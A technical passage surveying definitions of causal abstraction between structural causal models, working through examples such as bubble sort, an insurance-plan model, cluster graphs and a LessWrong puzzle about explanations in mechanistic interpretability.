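The bathtub's equilibrium model, which sets inflow equal to outflow, correctly predicts the effects of changing the valve or the inflow. But if someone keeps the tub fuller than usual by adding water, the pressure and the outflow rise, while the model predicts no change in either because the amount of water comes last in its causal order. The equilibrium model is therefore an exact transformation of the process only if the allowed interventions exclude actions like this one.

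The theorem also has a technical flaw. Its time index runs over all integers, so the process has no first step and the low-level equations have many solutions. In the example with halves, one solution is X1(t) = 4/3 + 2^(−t) and X2(t) = 2/3 + 2^(−t), and another is the constant history (4/3, 2/3). This violates the 2017 requirement of a unique solution, even though the model is acyclic. The conclusion about the limit is still correct because all solutions have the same limit. Starting the process from a given state at time 0 would remove the problem.

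Rubenstein and colleagues note that the theorem extends to nonlinear contractions, but the equilibrium equations are then only implicit. Weichwald's result on fresh noise shows why the noise must stay constant.

### Comparing sets of solutions

The definition by Geiger and colleagues requires τ to map the low-level solution set onto the high-level one, but it does not require solutions to be unique. The condition fails if τ is undefined for any low-level solution, as happens with an equilibrium model when a low-level history never settles.

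If the low-level model has no solution after an intervention, the high-level model must have none either. As a result, two unrelated models pass the test if neither has a solution under any allowed intervention.

### From bubble sort to a cyclic model

Geiger and colleagues illustrate cycles with bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly passing through it from left to right, comparing each pair of neighbouring items and swapping them if the left one is larger. Their low-level model has infinitely many variables, so it can represent lists of any length and any number of passes. The first row of variables contains the input, each later row contains the list after another pass, and unused positions are blank. Other variables record each comparison and the item that the pass is carrying to the right. The model is acyclic because each row depends only on the row before it.

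The abstraction has three steps. The first drops the variables for comparisons and carried items, so that each row is a direct function of the previous one. The formula that Geiger and colleagues print for this step loses items, turning (3, 1, 2) into a list that begins 1, 1. The correct rule is

new item i = min(old item i+1, largest of old items 1 to i),

where a blank counts as larger than any number. For the input (3, 2, 1), it gives these rows:

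| Row | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (input) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 and later | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The second step merges each column, from row 2 downwards, into one variable whose value is an infinite sequence. Position 1 becomes (2, 1, 1, …), position 2 becomes (1, 2, 2, …), and position 3 becomes (3, 3, 3, …).

This step creates the cycle. The 1 at position 1 in row 3 came from position 2 in row 2, and the 2 at position 2 in row 3 came from position 1 in row 2. The two merged variables therefore depend on each other, although no entry in the table depends on itself.

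More generally, merging creates a cycle whenever one group affects another and the second also affects the first, as in the earlier example where X1 affects Y1 and Y2 affects X2. These cycles do not affect solvability, because solving the merged equations amounts to solving the original ones. Merging the variables of a finite acyclic model therefore always gives a simple model. The bubble-sort model is infinite, but it has a first row, so one can still compute its unique solution row by row.

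The third step replaces each sequence with the value at which it settles, which gives 1, 2 and 3. Geiger and colleagues describe the result as a cyclic model that any sorted list solves. One can see why by writing s1, s2, … for the final values and requiring that another pass change nothing:

si = min(s(i+1), largest of s1 to si).

This holds at every position exactly when the list is sorted. But for the input (3, 2, 1), the list (5, 6, 7) also satisfies these equations, while the only low-level solution settles at (1, 2, 3). The high-level equations must therefore refer to the input as well. The equations for the contracting process did not need to, because its equilibrium does not depend on the starting state.

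Geiger and colleagues also say that the final model's equations map the unsorted input to the sorted output. With these equations, the solution sets match for every input, but the outputs no longer need to depend on each other.

The third step fails if people can also intervene on the merged variables. Suppose the input is (3, 2, 1) and someone fixes position 1 in every row from row 2 onwards:

- If they set it to 1 in every row, the list settles at (1, 1, 3).
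- If they set it to 7 in row 2 and to 1 afterwards, the 7 moves to the right and the list settles at (1, 3, 7).

Both sequences settle at 1, so both interventions become do(s1 = 1), but they affect the other positions differently. The final model is therefore reliable only for interventions on the input.

Setting a merged variable also means setting infinitely many low-level variables. Geiger and colleagues define a hard intervention as one on finitely many variables, so their definition excludes both these interventions and those of the equilibrium theorem.

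### What several solutions leave open

A computer memory cell can consist of two inverters, each of which outputs the opposite of the other's output. If a lamp shows the first output, the equations are

P = NOT Q, Q = NOT P, Lamp = P.

The equations have two solutions for (P, Q, Lamp): (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Which one occurs depends on what someone last stored in the cell, and the equations do not include this history.

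When a model has several solutions for the same context, a distribution over contexts no longer determines a distribution over states. A cell that nearly always stores 1 has the same solution set as one that stores 0 half the time. Comparing solution sets can therefore show that two models allow the same states, but not that they give those states the same probabilities.

The model also loses the rule that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else. If the cell stores 1, the lamp is already on. But do(Lamp = 1) has the solutions (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), so the model no longer implies that P is 1. The model cannot represent writing to the cell either. Setting P to 1 and then ending the intervention leaves a 1 in the cell, but the model's equations again allow both solutions.

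### Extending the 2019 definitions

Beckers and Halpern wrote their definitions for acyclic models, but they use this restriction only to ensure that M(u, i), the state in context u under intervention i, exists and is unique. The map ω_τ does not depend on the equations. The definition of τ-abstraction therefore still makes sense with cycles if both models have exactly one solution in every context under every allowed intervention. Strong abstraction fixes the set of allowed interventions, so both models must have unique solutions under a specific set of interventions, namely every low-level intervention for which ω_τ is defined and every high-level intervention. A simple model meets this requirement, except perhaps in some contexts of probability zero. One would have to exclude those contexts, because the 2019 definitions cover every context.

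This extension admits some natural summaries, such as the earlier example in which X1 affects Y1, Y2 affects X2, and the high-level variables are the pairs (X1, X2) and (Y1, Y2). The square commutes for every intervention on whole pairs, so without the extension, only the cycle in the high-level model prevents this from being a constructive abstraction. Equilibrium models still do not qualify, because τ is undefined for histories that never settle.

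For models with several solutions, one could compare the solution sets in each context. This would keep the 2019 requirement that the models agree in each context, but it would not determine which solution occurs.

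## What each definition requires, and where they disagree

The definitions of abstraction differ in what they compare and in how much they let the modeller choose. In the table, "the modeller's list" means the set of allowed interventions, and "must exist" means that any suitable map ω is enough.

| Definition | What must agree | ω | Interventions tested | Separate groups of variables | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
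| Exact transformation (2017) | Distributions | Must exist | The modeller's list | Not needed | Yes, with unique solutions |
| Uniform transformation (2019) | Distributions, for every distribution over contexts | Chosen | The modeller's list | Not needed | By extension |
| τ-abstraction (2019) | States in every context | Fixed by τ | The modeller's list | Not needed | By extension |
| Strong abstraction (2019) | States in every context | Fixed by τ | All those with an image under ω_τ | Not needed | By extension |
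| Constructive abstraction (2019) | States in every context | Fixed by τ | All those with an image under ω_τ | Needed | By extension |
| Soft abstraction (2023) | One application of the equations to every state | Must exist, and is then unique | The modeller's list, hard or soft | Not needed | The test does not exclude them |
| Perfect abstraction of causal spaces (2024) | Distributions | Fixed by τ and the groups | All settings of whole groups | Needed, for every variable | Yes |
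| Exact transformation with interventionals (2025) | Solution sets | Must exist | All those with an image under ω | Not needed | Yes |
| Constructive abstraction, journal version (2025) | Solution sets | Fixed by the alignment | All settings of whole groups | Needed | Yes |

### Which definitions imply which

The 2019 definitions form a chain in which every constructive abstraction is strong, every strong abstraction is a τ-abstraction, and every τ-abstraction is a uniform transformation. Fixing a distribution over low-level contexts and the matching distribution over high-level ones turns a uniform transformation into an exact one. Earlier examples show that none of these implications can be reversed. For instance, the switch and lamp give a uniform transformation that is not a τ-abstraction, and the energy example gives a τ-abstraction that is not strong.

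Soft abstraction implies τ-abstraction if all the allowed interventions are hard. The 2019 version of constructive abstraction implies the 2025 version, apart from how they treat inputs, because the interventions tested in the 2019 version include all settings of whole groups. A perfect abstraction between causal spaces that come from SCMs is an exact transformation for the same set of interventions. It need not be a τ-abstraction, because the distributions can match even when the individual contexts do not.

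Three examples distinguish most of the definitions: the difference version of the test case, with all four settings of X1 and X2 allowed; a chain whose mediator the high-level model omits; and averages of variables that can take any real value. For definitions that let the modeller choose the list of interventions, this comparison assumes that the list leaves out interventions on the mediator and on parts of a group.

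| Definition | Difference version | Omitted mediator | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact and uniform transformation | Pass, if ω also sets Y | Pass | Pass |
| τ-abstraction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Strong and constructive abstraction (2019) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Soft abstraction | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Perfect abstraction | Fail | Pass, if the mediator joins the effect's group | Pass |
| Constructive abstraction (2025) | Fail | Pass | Pass |

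The sum version, with its binary causes, passes every one of these tests.

### Consistency for one question at a time

All these definitions accept or reject a high-level model as a whole. In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim (2024) instead ask which questions can be answered correctly with it. They sort questions into observational, interventional and counterfactual levels.

In this definition, the maps τ group variables and merge values, as in constructive abstraction, and may leave variables out. A low-level question has a high-level counterpart only if it concerns whole groups of variables. The high-level model is consistent for that question if the probability it assigns to a high-level event equals the total probability of the low-level events that τ maps to that event. A model can therefore be an abstraction for one question but not for another.

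Their example is a drug that patients take in two doses. Half the patients are rich. Rich patients take the first dose and others do not, except that chance reverses this in 20% of cases. Patients take the second dose if they are rich and took the first, again with a 20% chance of reversal. Patients recover if they are rich and took both doses, with a 10% chance of reversal.

The high-level model leaves out wealth and has a treatment variable X, which is 1 if a patient took both doses. Of all patients, 34% take both doses, and 29% take both and recover, so the recovery rate among treated patients is 0.29/0.34, or about 0.853. For everyone else it is 0.1. A model that gives X = 1 a probability of 0.34 and uses these two recovery rates gives the correct answer to every observational question. But if someone gives everyone both doses, 90% of the rich and 10% of the others recover, or 50% overall.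 The model still predicts 85.3%, because it attributes the effect of being rich to the drug. To answer questions at all three levels, the high-level model has to keep wealth as an exogenous variable that affects both treatment and recovery.

Two models can also agree on interventions but disagree on counterfactuals, as the earlier pair with a fair coin Y showed. Xia and Bareinboim prove that consistency at one level almost never implies consistency at the next, so learning a reliable causal model from observations requires further assumptions.

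They also claim that counterfactual consistency is equivalent to constructive abstraction if each model may be replaced by another that gives the same answers at all three levels. This claim cannot hold for the 2019 definition as published, because that definition does not let a high-level model omit a common cause, such as wealth in the drug example. The claim requires a version of the definition that tests only interventions on whole groups.

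### The condition on merged values

Xia and Bareinboim require the abstract invariance condition for a model to be consistent for every question. If τ maps two low-level states to the same high-level state, putting either into the low-level equations must give the same high-level result in every context. This condition is the one-step test of soft abstraction without an intervention, and it ensures that high-level equations exist.

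In their version of the example, the probability of heart disease is 0.9 if only LDL is high and 0.1 if only HDL is high. Total cholesterol fails the condition, but the difference between LDL and HDL satisfies it.

The condition needs care when τ leaves out variables. Taken literally, it fails in the drug example because two states that differ only in wealth lead to different treatments, and because the second dose depends on the first, which belongs to the same group. One has to substitute these equations into each other before testing the condition.

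Xia and Bareinboim (2025) drop the condition. They point out that it is hard to verify when nobody knows the true model, and that methods for compressing data are likely to violate it. They instead treat a hard high-level intervention as a soft low-level one, in which the low-level setting is drawn at random from those that match the high-level intervention.

The example has two insurance companies with the same number of customers. The table gives each plan's share of each company's sales and the probability that the insurer approves a claim.

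| | Plan 1 (cheap) | Plan 2 (cheap) | Plan 3 (expensive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Company 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claim approved | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The high-level model records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive. Giving someone a cheap plan could lead to an approval probability of 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the plan. Xia and Bareinboim interpret it as giving a cheap plan chosen at random, in the proportions in which the customer's company sells them. The approval probability is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for company 1 and 0.26 for company 2, with an average of 0.5. The paper reports 0.596 because it weights the companies 0.7 and 0.3, although its model weights them equally.

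The high-level model keeps one part of the plan (whether it is cheap or expensive) and treats the hidden part (which cheap plan it is) as exogenous. This model has been proved consistent for every high-level question, provided that a high-level intervention, such as setting the plan to cheap, means choosing at random among the matching plans.

The same method accepts the difference version of the test case. With fair coins, do(S = 1) now means switching on X1 or X2 with equal probability. This gives the coin-flipping model introduced at the start, in which Y is 1 or −1 at random.

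This makes the effect of a high-level intervention depend on current sales habits. If a regulator made company 1 sell only plan 2 to its cheap customers, their approval rate would be 0.1 instead of 0.74. Spirtes and Scheines had the same worry about reporting one number for an ambiguous manipulation. The random choice is reasonable for someone who expects future interventions to resemble past sales, but the data cannot justify that expectation.

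### Counterfactuals when detail is missing

Xia and Bareinboim move the lost detail into an exogenous variable, so the high-level model is still an SCM, with an equation that determines the value of each endogenous variable. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, argues that such added variables sometimes correspond to nothing real. His argument assumes that some states cannot be divided into finer ones, and that every combination of values of separate exogenous variables must describe a different possible state.

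Suppose X is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, and Y = X. A coarser variable Z records only whether X is above 40. Z does not determine Y, so an SCM with Z in place of X needs another exogenous variable W for the missing detail. W must have at least 60 values to distinguish the 60 states above 40. When Z is "40 or below", this gives at least 60 combinations of Z and W for only 40 states. If Z divided the range at 50 instead, W could be the position within each half, and each combination would correspond to exactly one state.

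The insurance model has the same problem if the three plans are the finest states. Its hidden part takes the value plan 1 or plan 2 even when the customer has plan 3, so two combinations describe the same state.

A deterministic low-level model can therefore have a coarser description that is irreducibly probabilistic, and definitions that require an SCM at both levels exclude such descriptions. Adding a second effect, A = X, also violates the causal Markov principle, because the two effects remain dependent given their only common cause in the model. Given that X is at most 40, Y differs from 10 with probability 39/40, but given also that A = 10, Y is certain to be 10.

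Beckers argues that telling the modeller to choose better variables than Z is useless without independent criteria for a good choice. He also doubts that critics could show that every system lacks finest states, and does not think a theory of counterfactuals should depend on that claim.

A natural way to answer counterfactual questions about the coarse model would be to translate them back to the low-level one. Beckers sets this idea aside for three reasons:

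- A suitable deterministic low-level model may not exist.
- Concepts such as "civil war" and "inflation" are too vague to have a stable map τ from detailed states.
- Translating back requires a probability for each low-level state that could realise a high-level value, and for each low-level intervention that could carry out a high-level one. Judea Pearl concluded in 2017, for the simpler case of a single model, that exact probabilities for such interventions rest on ad hoc assumptions.

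The sales proportions in the insurance example are an assumption of this last kind.

Beckers instead defines counterfactuals directly for probabilistic models. If the model includes all the real causes of a variable, he treats the variable's outcomes under different interventions as independent. Suppose Y is a fair coin flip whatever the value of X, and has no other cause. If we observe X = 0 and Y = 0, the probability that Y would have been 1 under X = 1 is 1/2, whereas the two earlier SCMs with the same interventional distributions give 0 and 1. His account requires the Markov principle, so it covers the example with Z and Y but not the one that adds A.

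### Comparing graphs instead of functions

Tara Anand and others introduced cluster graphs in 2023 for cases when someone knows which low-level variables affect which, but not the equations. A cluster graph puts every low-level variable into a group and draws an arrow from one group to another if any member of the first directly affects a member of the second. A two-headed arrow joins two groups if a member of one shares an exogenous cause with a member of the other. The cluster graph must have no cycles.

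Xia and Bareinboim use cluster graphs to supply the causal assumptions that observations don't provide. It may be feasible to draw the causal arrows between a few objects in a 128 × 128 image, even though it would be impossible to draw them between all its pixels.

A cluster graph does not record how values merge. The sum and difference versions of the test case have the same graph, with one arrow from {X1, X2} to {Y}, so the graph cannot show that S is a good summary in one version and a bad summary in the other.

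*Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* compares two notions of consistency. A causal graph implies that certain probabilities are equal and others are not. For example, an arrow from X to Y with no common cause implies that P(y | x) = P(y | do(x)) and that Y depends on X. Graphical consistency requires every such relation implied by the coarse graph to hold in the low-level model when groups of low-level variables replace the high-level variables. Functional consistency requires the square to commute for all settings of whole groups. The paper states functional consistency for α-abstractions, which consist of a set of relevant low-level variables, a map that groups them, and a value map for each group.

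The two notions coincide if the value maps are one-to-one, so that a high-level value is just a list of the group's low-level values. In that case:

- If the abstraction is functionally consistent and leaves out no variable, the high-level graph must be the cluster graph.
- Every cluster graph belongs to some functionally consistent abstraction of this kind.

The proofs rely on faithfulness, which excludes effects that cancel by coincidence.

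Merging values can remove arrows. Suppose Y consists of a copy of X and an independent coin toss, and the value map keeps only the coin toss. The high-level model is functionally consistent, and X has no effect on Y in that model, but the cluster graph still has an arrow from X to Y.

Merging can also add arrows if one follows Xia and Bareinboim in allowing values with different effects to merge. In the insurance example, the low-level graph runs from company to plan to approval. The high-level graph needs another arrow from company to approval, because the company affects which cheap plan a customer has. If X is the variable with merged values and Y is one of its effects, Xia and Bareinboim add edges by three rules:

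- A cause of X also becomes a direct cause of Y.
- If X shares a hidden cause with Z, then Y shares a hidden cause with both of them.
- If Z is another effect of X, then Y and Z share a hidden cause, namely the detail that X has lost.

They prove that the enlarged graph expresses exactly the constraints that hold among the high-level variables, so an analyst can use standard methods on it. In the insurance example, the analyst calculates the approval rate for cheap plans within each company and averages over companies.

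### Leaving a variable out of the graph

Cluster graphs cannot omit a variable. In an example from *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions*, smoking and air pollution both cause tar deposits, which cause lung cancer and shortness of breath. Nobody can measure the tar. Grouping tar with smoking makes pollution a cause of that group, and one can no longer intervene on smoking and pollution independently. Grouping tar with lung cancer makes that group a cause of shortness of breath.

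The paper therefore introduces partial cluster graphs, which can omit tar. These graphs have an arrow from one group to another if a path leads there through omitted variables only, and a two-headed arrow between two groups if an omitted variable affects both in this way. Smoking and pollution then each have arrows to both illnesses, and a two-headed arrow joins the illnesses because the amount of tar makes them vary together. The two results about cluster graphs also hold for partial ones, except that the graph no longer has to include every variable.

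The paper also claims that α-abstraction is equivalent to constructive abstraction if every low-level state arises in some context. Like the claim about counterfactual consistency, this one depends on the version of constructive abstraction. The 2019 version excludes models that omit a mediator, such as the tar example. The equivalence also requires constructive abstraction to compare distributions rather than contexts, because only the distributions match in the earlier example of two drugs that each cure half the patients.

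### Several detailed models in one coarse model

The definitions so far relate one low-level model to one high-level model. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) lets several low-level models describe different parts of the same high-level model by dropping the requirement that every high-level variable has low-level counterparts. Each value map must still be surjective, so a low-level model has to account for every value of the high-level variables in its part.

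Suppose ecologists want a model of hunting, predators, deer and squirrels, but have only two partial models. One covers hunting, deer, squirrels and berry bushes. The other covers wolves, eagles, squirrels and two species of deer. The mapping from the first model drops the berry bushes and keeps the other variables. The mapping from the second combines wolves and eagles into predators, and the two deer species into deer.

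Neither map gives a complete high-level state, so neither is an exact transformation or a τ-abstraction. Consistency applies only to the part of the high-level model that each detailed model covers, and the remaining variables become exogenous. An embedding resembles inclusion between causal spaces, which also goes from a smaller system to a larger one, but an embedding can also merge variables and values.

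Schooltink and Zennaro use embeddings to combine data sets with different levels of detail, and to look for joint models that agree with several partial ones. The partial models need to share some variables, as these share deer and squirrels, because data sets with no variables in common contain no information about how the variables in one depend on those in the other.

### A model that passes on two inputs

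Even a model that passes the commuting-square test may misdescribe how the low-level system works. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on LessWrong, argues this with five binary variables. In a version that fits the post's numbers, X1 and X2 are inputs and the other equations are

X3 = X1, X4 = X2, X5 = X3.

The output X5 depends on X1 and not on X2. The high-level model is a chain, Y2 = Y1 and Y3 = Y2, and the map is

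τ(x1, x2, x3, x4, x5) = (x2, x3, x5).

Y1 therefore takes its value from the irrelevant input. The only allowed inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The last two rows of the table include inputs other than these two. The intervention do(X3 = y) implements the high-level intervention do(Y2 = y).

| Inputs (X1, X2) | Intervention | Low-level result after τ | High-level result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
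| (1, 1) | None | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0, 0) | do(X3 = 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | do(X3 = 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | None | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | None | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |

The high-level model passes every test on the allowed inputs but fails whenever X1 and X2 differ. The author says that it falsely suggests that X2 causes the output, and that the definition of constructive abstraction in Geiger and colleagues' journal paper has the same weakness.

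The author argues that the model is not a valid abstraction, even if the inputs are always equal and it therefore makes no wrong predictions. Interpretability researchers want to know how a network computes its answers so that they can predict what it does with new inputs. If they find that a network adds two numbers, they can predict its output for any pair, whereas this high-level model gives the wrong prediction for (1, 0).

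One commenter pointed out that no finite range of inputs can rule out such surprises, because for any model that passes on n inputs, one can construct a low-level model that behaves identically on those and differently on the next. The author agreed, but said the main point was the quality of the explanation on the original two inputs, and that the failure on new ones only reveals the problem. Another commenter wanted to allow explanations that hold only for a narrow range, as long as they include the condition, here X1 = X2. The author answered that the condition would make the predictions correct without making the explanation a good one. The author suggests that the puzzle has no easy fix, but does not argue for this.

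Like the difference version, the puzzle passes if the conflicting setting never occurs. The model fails under definitions that require testing every setting of X1 and X2, because (0, 0) and (1, 0) both give Y1 = 0 but lead to different outputs.

On the restricted range, however, under the formal definition, the successful tests support only the claim that the pair of inputs causes the output, not the claim that X2 is the cause. The post assigns both inputs to Y1's group, and x1 and x2 are equal on (0, 0) and (1, 1), so τ would be the same map if it used x1 instead of x2. An alignment that assigned only X2 to Y1 would fail the journal's test, because if X1 has the default value 0, setting X2 to 1 leaves the output at 0, while the high-level model predicts 1. To find out which input matters, a researcher with access to the network can run it on (1, 0).
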